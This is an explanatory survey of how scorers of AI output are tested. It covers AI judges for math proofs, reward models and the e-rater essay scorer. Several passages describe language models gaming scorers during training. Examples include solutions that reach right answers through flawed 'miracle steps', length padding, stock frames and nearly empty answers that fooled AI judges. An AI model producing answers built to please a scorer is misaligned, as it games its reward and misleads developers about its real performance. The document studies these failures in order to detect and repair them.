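Judges did better when they reasoned for longer. For example, gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling every step rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. GPT-5 was also better at finding the first error when asked to label every step (75.7) than when asked to name the first wrong step directly (69.7).

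Taking a majority vote among several quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also reports that voting barely helped judges catch more errors on this benchmark. This makes sense if most individual judgments miss the same error, because the majority will then miss it too.

On all but a few problems, the three models that wrote the solutions labelled a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This suggests that checking can be easier than solving for strong models, although the older, weaker judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested showed little sign of this.

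### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A scorer that looks only at the final answer will pass the pens solution in which two errors cancel out. Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions that contained a wrong step was 3.5% for school-level problems, 18.8% for the MATH collection, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another Olympiad-level collection. The solutions came from language models from 2024 or earlier, and the annotators counted missing justifications as errors, so these figures don't measure how often current models make false calculations.

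*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in solutions that reach the right answer into six types. A model might test a few cases and declare a rule proved, divide by a quantity that could be zero, or assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral. An error might not affect the result, as when a model finds −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. An invalid method might happen to work, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the last type, called a miracle step, the correct expression appears with no valid derivation.

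Miracle steps may come from recalling the answer. When the researchers asked a small model for answers without any working, the correct one was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other flaws. Sixty-four attempts leave room for lucky guesses, but guessing alone is unlikely to explain such high rates on problems with so many possible answers. A judge that has memorized the same results would be especially likely to pass these solutions.

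Larger models made fewer such errors but still made some. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which their small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the right answer. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but its reasoning was flawed in 4 of those cases. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, with flawed reasoning in 12.

Training on final-answer labels rewards these solutions as much as sound ones. Suppose a model writes four solutions to the pens question. One is sound, one has two errors that cancel out, and two have wrong totals. A common training method gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely. The average here is 0, so training favours both the sound solution and the one with cancelling errors.

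In *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer more often as training went on, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When the researchers treated those solutions as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with better results on competition problems. They suggest that flawed solutions help a model early in training, when it can rarely produce sound ones, but hold it back later. Another language model identified the flaws, so the 30% is an estimate.

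*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm a scorer's mistakes do in training depends less on its overall error rate than on whether the model being trained can find and repeat an error that the scorer accepts. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while repeatable ones can stop progress or undo it. A scorer that misses 5% of errors at random may therefore be safer than one that misses only 2%, if all of those are unproved generalizations. Planted-error tests help here because the developer knows the type of every error and can report results for each type.

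### Training a model to check proofs

The poor results of small reward models do not mark the limit of what training can achieve. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large language model to check proofs without a reference solution, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list any problems it found and then predict the score. Its reward, as long as it followed the required format, was

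$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

This reward has the same weakness as final-answer labels. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that predicts 0.5 earns the full reward even if it invented the error it cites. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and this measurement, so the improvement needs support from other evidence.

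The verifier also helped to label new proofs for its own training. It checked each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every reported problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score survived the review, the proof received that score. This method can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each of eight independent checks has a 20% chance of finding an error. A majority finds it about 1% of the time, but at least one check finds it 83% of the time ($1-0.8^8$). Accepting any single objection would also increase false alarms, so the meta-verifier has to review the objections.

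With this verifier as its reward model, DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs and check its own work. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed 64 separate checks. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had all passed every check, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is indirect but strong evidence that the checking worked, since the system had no reference solutions to compare with.

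### Proof grading in 2026

Giving a proof the right number of points is harder than deciding whether it is sound. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors by hand in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose errors that should lose specific points under a marking scheme from MathArena, which tests language models on competition problems. Two experts graded the 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. The language models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without either. These figures don't show how often the judges missed an error, because a judge could find every error and still get a low kappa by deducting too many points. They also come from only six problems.

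Reference solutions seem to help weaker judges most. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges were as accurate as leading ones when they had a reference solution. It cites another study in which cheap judges trailed by about 10% without one.

Judges now also assess research-level proofs. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, a proof passes if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 judgments accept it. One author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong proofs about 6% of the time. The review also could not measure how many correct proofs the judges had rejected.

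Outside mathematics, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether AI agents' work met 2,586 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.95. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the ProcessBench score.) With different checking software around it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.52, mainly because it rejected 1,093 criteria that the agents had met. Most of the criteria concerned the outcome and only 411 concerned the process, so the high scores are mainly evidence that these judges can check results.

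### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors are easy to produce and control, but a scorer that finds them may not find the errors that language models make on their own. Typical instructions, such as those printed in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), ask a model to make one subtle mistake and reason logically from it to a wrong answer. Solutions written without such instructions may contain several mistakes, or mistakes that can't be seen in any single line. In one Hard2Verify proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for one input and then treated it as true for all inputs, and an open-source judge accepted the step. To catch that error, a judge has to notice that a justification is missing. Reward models find such omissions difficult to detect even when they are planted. On PRMBench, the 72-billion-parameter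 Qwen model scored 78.6 on confident false statements but 60.3 on missing conditions.

Skill at finding planted errors carries over in part to natural ones. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes an error-finding method that was developed on planted errors and kept a strong advantage over a simpler method on natural ones, although the problems were short exercises in logic and common sense. In their work on contrastive mutual information, Lee and colleagues trained the same small model on the same solutions with step labels from four different methods. The method that did worst on PRMBench, which uses planted errors, also did worst on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. But the best method beat another by 11 points on PRMBench and by only 0.2 points on ProcessBench. The benchmarks also differ in their problems and scoring, which may explain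 some of the difference between these gaps.

People may plant more realistic errors than language models do. Ospanov and colleagues compared their 48 hand-made solutions with 48 that Claude Opus 4.6 had altered, and the judges' kappa averaged 0.07 lower on the hand-made ones. Judges that did well on one set generally did well on the other, so machine-planted errors may be good enough for ranking judges, even if they make every judge look slightly too capable.

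The benefit of training on planted errors is less certain. The same researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on machine-planted errors, and its kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, its kappa rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, still close to chance. The training data also covered the competition problems used in the test, so the model may have learned what good solutions to those problems look like. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors in multiplication problems included nearly all the mistakes a model made naturally, but training on them did not teach it to correct itself. Correcting one's own work differs from judging someone else's, but the result shows that realistic errors alone don't guarantee useful training.

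A developer can avoid much of the problem by starting with errors that a model made on its own. An expert takes a flawed solution from the model that the scorer will judge, corrects the first wrong step and everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The corrected version should score higher than the original. A reworded copy of the flawed solution serves as the control, and its score should hardly change.

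## Testing with answers written to please the scorer

Planted errors show whether a scorer detects a mistake in an otherwise honest solution. But when scores matter, people may write the whole answer to please the scorer, and training may push a language model to do the same. E-rater, an automated essay scorer, gave high marks to bad essays from both invited writers and a nonsense generator. Few students could imitate the generator in an exam, but a language model has far more chances to find such weaknesses during training.

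Researchers have long worried that automatic essay scoring works only when people write in good faith. As late as 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that tested this directly.

### A stock frame and a prepared answer

A stock frame is text that fits almost any prompt once the writer inserts the subject. For example, an essay might open with "People have always disagreed about school vacations, and both sides deserve careful attention" and continue in the same way for five tidy paragraphs without making an argument. If the same frame scores well on many prompts, the scorer is giving too much reward for qualities that don't depend on the prompt.

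A prepared answer is written for one known prompt. For the question about lengthening the school year, a writer could collect words that appear in top-scoring essays, such as "retention", and combine them into an essay without sound reasoning. If the essay scores well, the scorer is probably relying on an answer template.

A developer can tell these weaknesses apart by scoring both essays on the familiar prompt and on a new one. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 6.

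| Bad essay | Human mark | Scorer that rewards general features | Scorer that relies on a template for the school-year prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock frame, school-year prompt | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stock frame, new prompt | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Prepared answer, school-year prompt | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Same prepared answer, new prompt | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An essay that combines both tricks might fool either scorer, so it wouldn't show which weakness was responsible.

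It also helps to start from an honest essay and change it, because a scorer may overrate a writer for unrelated reasons. If $S$ is the scorer's mark and $H$ is the human mark, then

$$\text{undeserved gain} = \big(S_{\text{changed}}-S_{\text{honest}}\big)-\big(H_{\text{changed}}-H_{\text{honest}}\big)$$

Suppose a student pads an essay by repeating two paragraphs. The scorer's mark rises from 4 to 5, while the human mark falls from 4 to 3. The undeserved gain is 2 points.

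### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write two essays for each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower, and to explain why each would be misscored. Participants included students, linguistics professors and writing assessment specialists from ETS. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for.

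According to ETS, 27 people sent in 63 essays. Two trained readers marked each essay without knowing what its writer intended, and the researchers compared e-rater's mark with the readers' average. E-rater agreed with the readers much less than they agreed with each other:

| | Two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 52% | about 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | about 65% |
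| Correlation | .82 | .42 and .37 |

The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. They expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26 of them. It overrated 20 by at least one point, including eight by two points or more. They expected it to underrate 24 essays, but it underrated only 10 of them, which is no better than guessing.

This difference makes sense because a writer can get too high a mark just by supplying what e-rater counts, but can get too low a mark only by writing a good essay that lacks those things, and good essays usually have them. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring by an American association of English teachers, describes some exceptions, in which e-rater gave unfairly low marks to essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

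The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times, either exactly or with a reworded first sentence and a few other changes. The copies added no content, so this is strong evidence that e-rater rewarded length itself. Other successful essays rambled or used faulty logic but contained relevant words and complex sentences. NCTE adds that some essays got the top mark of 6 from e-rater, but very low marks from human readers, because they repeated key phrases from the prompt and agreed with it instead of analyzing it.

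The study didn't separate general weaknesses from templates. The first version of e-rater had a separate scorer for each prompt, and nobody tried the same essay on other prompts. The study also had no honest version of each essay for comparison. Six of the 26 successes were half-point differences, which could easily come from a disagreement between the two readers. The larger differences are harder to explain that way.

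ETS responded by adding flags that send overly repetitive essays to human raters. Other filters look for essays that share very few words with the prompt. These filters catch copied paragraphs and essays on the wrong subject, but an essay that uses the right words in a bad argument could pass both.

### A generator of meaningless essays

The BABEL generator takes one to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay full of long, rare words in roughly grammatical sentences. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how Perelman and three undergraduates built the program in 2014, meeting once a week for four weeks. Perelman had directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was a prominent critic of automatic scoring.

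Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays, each with one issue essay and one argument essay, to a practice website where ETS used e-rater to score GRE essays. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6, and 16 received a 6. The essays he quotes from the two tasks share much of their structure, with different keywords placed in stock frames. Each includes a claim that its subject will always be part of human life, followed by one that places the subject in a branch of philosophy.

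Perelman made the longer essays by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. Of the 16 essays that received a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. This suggests that length helped, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many lower-scoring essays were just as long.

The ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and raised no warning flags. The 2016 version, which had new measures of grammar and coherence, gave somewhat lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers still considered the scores much too high.

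They then trained a detector to tell BABEL essays from real ones using e-rater's own measurements. They chose real essays on the same prompts with a similar spread of e-rater scores. The detector classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. This was easy partly because the vocabulary scores of the BABEL essays didn't overlap with those of the real ones.

The same measurements could therefore give the essays high marks and also be used to detect them. E-rater adds up weighted features, so more of a rewarded feature usually raises the score, even when the amount is far beyond what any real writer produces. A detector can flag that same extreme value. Reward models aren't simple weighted sums, but their developers can similarly check for answers that are much longer, more formatted or otherwise more extreme than the training data.

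When Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged either 76 or 90 of them (the paper gives both totals). Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score, so the detector does little harm to honest writers. Its perfect test result is weaker evidence that it would catch other tricks, because every fake essay came from the same program.

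The researchers also tried a more general measure, based on whether the words in an essay belong together. They averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of content words:

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of content words and $v_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. On an opinion task from an English proficiency test, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.132, and the two groups' values overlapped very little. On a task that asked for a comparison of two sources, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.103, with much more overlap. A high value shows that an essay's words are related, but its argument may still not make sense.

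### Could a student do this?

Cahill and colleagues thought students were unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay in an exam. Perelman agreed that no student could use the generator there, so he called the detector a solution to a problem that didn't exist. He had wanted to show that e-rater ignored meaning. Students could exploit this in milder ways, such as memorizing rare words and padding their sentences, and the detector would probably miss such essays.

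Milder tricks raise scores less, at least when used one at a time. Cahill and colleagues summarize a 2014 study by Bejar and others, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score didn't change for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman replied that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He is right that the study doesn't test heavy use of rare words, but a student who replaced a much larger share would need many suitable synonyms and would probably misuse some of them.

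Time is another obstacle, because students had 30 minutes for each GRE essay and would have had to write about 32 words a minute, without pausing to think, to reach 950 words. A typical essay has about 500. Memorizing connecting phrases is much easier, and some students have done so. Perelman cites a 1983 report about a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which human readers noticed "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph.

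How well a trick works also depends on the scorer. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, Higgins and Heilman altered answers to short test questions by making them longer, reusing words from the prompt, or adding general academic words. They tested three open-source scorers that had done well in a public competition. Some simple changes had large effects, but these varied greatly between scorers, and the researchers concluded that they could not predict from a scorer's design alone how easy it would be to fool. Developers therefore have to test each scorer separately.

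An answer that relies on stock phrases can score well if content counts for little. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study of Criterion, a classroom program based on e-rater, in which content explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores. A student with weak content but good language would lose few marks under such a scorer.

### Is length a fault or a sign of skill?

Both sides agree that longer essays tend to get higher marks, from people as well as from software. They disagree about why. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that short exams create most of the connection. He compared results from several sources, including College Board research and his own tests at MIT:

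| Time allowed | Variation in marks that length explains | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% | .63 to .77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | .32 or less |

He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays of up to 1,250 words, in which length explained only 1.7% of the variation in scores. In his view, when students have to write quickly about something they haven't considered before, word count becomes the main difference between their essays. A scorer trained on such essays then learns to rely on word count.

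The comparison is suggestive, but the studies differed in their writers and questions as well as in time. A word limit alone also weakens the connection between length and marks, because if everyone writes nearly the same amount, length can't explain much of the difference in marks.

Cahill and colleagues give the usual defence that people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. ETS researcher Paul Deane went further in 2013, arguing that students who produce text easily have more attention left for their argument. Perelman objected that much of the evidence came from schoolchildren writing for 12 to 15 minutes, and that typing and spell checkers have since changed how students write.

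Length can be a reasonable sign of skill when people are trying to answer the question, but it is a bad thing to reward directly. E-rater gave more marks when paragraphs were repeated, even though the extra words took no extra skill. A scorer can also be unfair to good short answers. Perelman mentions that Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automatic scoring, ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers, and it received only 2s and 3s.

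### Memorized answers in real exams

The best evidence that memorized text matters in a real exam is indirect. In one ETS study, GRE issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The difference was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, who mostly share the same language. The researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorize long passages of correct, general text, which human raters would mark down as off topic but e-rater would not. The gap for mainland China was smaller on the argument task, where such text is harder to fit in.

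A later ETS study found that issue essays from China were longer than average and contained more language errors. E-rater gave too much credit for length and penalized errors too little, which could produce a gap even if nobody had memorized anything. Memorized passages would also make essays longer, so the explanations may overlap. Comparing essays is a better way to find copied text, and ETS built software to detect passages that closely resemble another person's essay.

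Memorizing a full answer to each prompt would take far more effort than memorizing a frame that works on every prompt, which is probably why coaching schools would favour a frame. GRE writing prompts are public, but the 2010 comparison of scorers included 113 issue prompts, so a 500-word essay for each would come to more than 56,000 words. ETS also reports a study that sent people 27, 54 or 108 prompts to practise on before a real GRE. Most spent less than an hour practising, however many prompts they had.

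ETS's use of e-rater as a check on human marks limited how much such a frame could raise a score. By 2020, however, an ETS web page that Perelman quotes said that an essay's final GRE score was the average of the human and e-rater marks if the two closely agreed. If they did not, another human rated the essay. So if a half-point difference counted as close agreement, an essay that e-rater overrated by half a point could gain a quarter of a point.

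Pearson has added more human marking to PTE Academic, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, both people and software now mark the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, including essays, descriptions of images and summaries of lectures. If the marks differ, a second person decides. Software alone still marks pronunciation and fluency.

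Pearson tells test takers that they won't notice a difference as long as they give "genuine responses", but it doesn't mention memorized templates. E2Language's *PTE Updates and Enhancements 2025* warns that answers that follow a rigid script may go to a person for review. That warning comes from a company that sells preparation for the test, and neither company gives figures on how often people and software disagree.

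### Essays written by language models

Language models can easily write 500 fluent words on any prompt. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models from 2023 and 2024 write 100 essays on each of two GRE issue prompts. Professional GRE raters scored all 2,000 essays without knowing that language models had written any of them. E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' for every model. The table shows five of the models.

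| Model | Average human mark | Average e-rater mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1, 13 billion parameters | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The human raters' average scores for the ten models spanned almost three points, but e-rater's spanned only 1.3. E-rater also scored GPT-4o higher than Gemini, while the raters preferred Gemini. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's features work well enough for human essays, in which good language and good content usually go together. The models' essays had almost faultless language but shallow content.

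E-rater overrated the essays because they came from a new kind of writer, for whom the usual connection between language and content was weaker. Nobody had asked or trained these models to please e-rater. A reward model can overrate answers for the same reason when they come from a language model newer than those in its training data.

### When the writer is being trained

Reinforcement learning adds constant feedback from the scorer. The people in the 2001 study had a description of e-rater and wrote a few essays each. A language model may write hundreds of thousands of answers during training, often returning to the same prompts, and the training method uses every score to adjust it. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 happens to exploit a weakness in the reward model. The chance of finding one among 63 answers is

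$$1-(1-0.0001)^{63} \approx 0.6\%$$

Among a million answers, there would be about 100.

Training then makes those answers more common, even with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the standard form of this penalty, the model that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

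where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. If the exploiting answers score 2 points more than all the others and $\beta$ is 0.2, their odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A kind of answer that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would then make up about 69% of answers. With $\beta$ at 0.4, it would make up only about 1.5%. Real training may stop well short of this balance, but the calculation shows how a rare weakness can become the model's usual behaviour. It also shows that only the difference in reward matters, whether or not the answer deserves it.

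In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some AI judges accepted nearly empty answers. They first noticed this weakness when a language model exploited it during training. They also found that retraining judges on such cases reduced the problem to near zero.

A language model can easily produce long, orderly text, and training can teach it to write answers that please the scorer even if it has no intention of cheating. The argument that students can't write this way in an exam is therefore little reassurance when the scorer is a reward model or AI judge.

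Training can find a stock frame more easily than a prepared answer, because the frame raises the score on every prompt and each batch of answers can reinforce it. Likely examples are extra length, headings and lists. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied favoured longer answers, especially on pairs they hadn't seen in training. Every answer that a language model writes during reinforcement learning is likewise new to the reward model. A prepared answer raises the score only when its prompt comes up again, so it should become more of a problem when developers repeat a small set of prompts many times.

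### Rising reward and flat marks

The usual sign of this problem is a reward that keeps rising while independent marks stay flat or fall. Independent marks are ones not used in training, preferably given by people or by a scorer with different weaknesses, since another AI judge built on the same language model may make the same mistakes.

Best-of-N can show this pattern without training the model that writes the answers. Sampling more solutions can never lower the verifier's highest score, but as Cobbe and colleagues sampled more, the solutions their verifier chose eventually became less accurate. In Ding and colleagues' training runs, the rise in reward was partly justified because the model solved more problems, but the reasoning behind its correct answers was flawed about as often as before.

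Scoring new prompts as well as the training prompts helps to show which strategy the model has learned:

| What the model has learned | Reward on training prompts | Reward on new prompts | Independent marks on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write better answers | Rises | Rises | Rise |
| A stock frame that the scorer likes | Rises | Rises | Stay flat or fall |
| Prepared answers to the training prompts | Rises | Stays flat | Stay flat |

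These patterns can overlap. If a model improves a little and also learns a frame, the reward rises faster than the marks. Prepared answers may be correct, so independent marks on the training prompts should show whether the model has learned good answers to those prompts or only answers that the scorer rates highly.

A developer can estimate how much of the gain might come from length by measuring, before training, how reward varies with length among answers to the same prompts. Suppose each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 points of reward. If training raises the average length from 200 to 400 words and the average reward from 1.0 to 2.0, length could account for 0.8 of the 1-point gain. The same calculation works for the number of headings or list items. This calculation can't show that the extra words are useless, because a longer solution may include steps that the old one left out. A person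 can check whether they are useless by cutting an answer down to its essential content and grading both versions.

Independent marks are expensive, so developers may collect too few to notice a real change. If marks vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1 point, then 200 separate answers from before training and 200 from after give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}}=0.10$$

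for the difference in averages. A change of less than about 0.2 points could then pass for no change at all. Using the same prompts before and after training usually makes the comparison more precise.

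## Matching the repair to the failure

Different faults can produce the same low score, so a developer should find out which fault a scorer has before retraining it. The table matches test results to their most likely cause.

| Result | Likely fault | Explanation to rule out | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops only on new prompts | Answer templates | The new prompts are harder | Train on more prompts, with fewer answers to each |
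| Reward gaps hardly change with a swapped question | Prompt-free reward | The wrong answers contain mistakes that are visible without the question | Add answers from other prompts as negatives |
| An AI judge fails only with a changed answer key | Recall of the known result | The false key was implausible, and the judge had no instruction to follow it anyway | Compare answers with the key by program, or use a stronger judge |
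| The scorer catches slips but misses consistent errors, such as a misread number | It doesn't check the answer against the question | Consistent errors are harder to spot | Add pairs in which only one answer fits the question |

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on pairs of answers to school math problems. The model picks the better answer in 86% of new pairs for prompts it was trained on, and in 77% of pairs for new prompts.

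Most of the 9-point drop, which looks like template learning, arises because the second set of prompts is harder. The developer checks this by training a second model on that set. The second model scores 84% on the first model's prompts and 79% on its own. Training on a set's own prompts therefore adds only 2 points, and the difference in difficulty accounts for the other 7.

Next, the developer removes the question from the 400 pairs on new prompts, and accuracy falls from 77% to 70%. The model keeps 20 of its 27 points above chance, or 74%. This could mean either that the model is rewarding presentation or that it is finding mistakes that are visible without the question.

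Sorting the pairs by type of mistake answers the question. In half of them, the wrong answer contains an arithmetic error such as 3 × 14 = 44. In the other half, the writer misread 14 pens as 16 and correctly worked out the price of 16.

| Mistake in the wrong answer | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in the calculation | 88% | 86% |
| Misread question | 66% | 54% |
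| All pairs | 77% | 70% |

Nobody can reliably spot a misreading without the question, and the model's 54% is close to chance, since the standard error for 200 separate prompts is 3.5 points. The model kept so much of its accuracy because it still caught the slips, which is not a fault. Its fault is that it catches only 66% of the misreadings even with the question.

The 88% could still come from a preference for better presentation. The developer therefore compares faulty versions of correct solutions with harmless rewordings. The model prefers the harmless rewording 85% of the time, so presentation explains little of the 88%. The developer should add training pairs with misread questions, but keep some kinds of misreading, such as confused units, for testing only.

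### Adding answers from other prompts

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried to make reward models use the prompt by showing them answers to other prompts. They combined each prompt's preferred and rejected answers with those of two other prompts chosen at random. The six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, one answer belongs to the original prompt, and it counts as the winner even if people had rejected it. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the original prompt, and the pair counts as a tie.

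These labels make general habits, such as favoring longer answers, less useful to the model. When the question is about pens, a short answer about pens now beats a long one about wildflowers, and two answers to other questions tie regardless of length.

Most of the new pairs were too easy to teach the model much. The researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept the pairs where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million pairs, which they added to the original 700,000.

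Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The chosen answers' length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% to 63%.

But accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggested that general habits matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less to repair. The new pairs may also have taught relevance at the expense of correctness, because they rank a wrong solution to the right question above a correct solution to another one. Borrowed answers would probably do little for the model in the audit, since a solution for 16 pens looks far more relevant than an answer about wildflowers.

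### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues changed the order of training instead of adding pairs. For each batch, they calculated the prompt-free gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers one answer regardless of the question. They sorted the pairs into two clusters by this gap and trained only on the cluster with the smaller gaps. The other pairs could return to the pool for later training a limited number of times. The cutoff between the clusters followed a moving average of recent batches.

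"Small" includes negative gaps, where the model's general preference favours the rejected answer. Training on such a pair either weakens that preference or teaches the model to use the question. If the general preference already favours the chosen answer, training may only strengthen it.

In the earlier rectangle example, the pair with the wrong method had a prompt-free gap of 0, so this training would start with that pair. It would postpone the pair with the multiplication error, which had a gap of 1.75, although a scorer needs to learn to reject that error too.

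The method worked well on deliberately flawed data. When people had preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs, it raised a small model's average on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8. When the data included the added pairs that reversed people's preferences, it raised the average by 5.2 points, to within half a point of the model's average without those pairs. On 300,000 ordinary pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72% with standard training, 77% with RRM and 82% with this method.

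Reordering can only use the pairs that a dataset contains, so if almost every preferred answer is longer than the rejected one, there are few exceptions to learn from. The split between prompt-free and prompt-related reward may be inexact, so the researchers use it only to choose training pairs and don't score answers by the prompt-related part.

### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on examples similar to the planted errors used in tests. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers, making good ones worse or poor ones better on a single quality. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

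The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. The loss for a tie with reward gap $\Delta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses get equal scores, and rises to 1.13 when their scores differ by 2. Training on these ties discourages the reward model from rewarding length or tone, and the researchers don't have to know in advance which habits it might pick up.

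A 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with this method. It also did better with this method than with RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change to the input, such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. Versions trained without any ties did worse than those trained with them.

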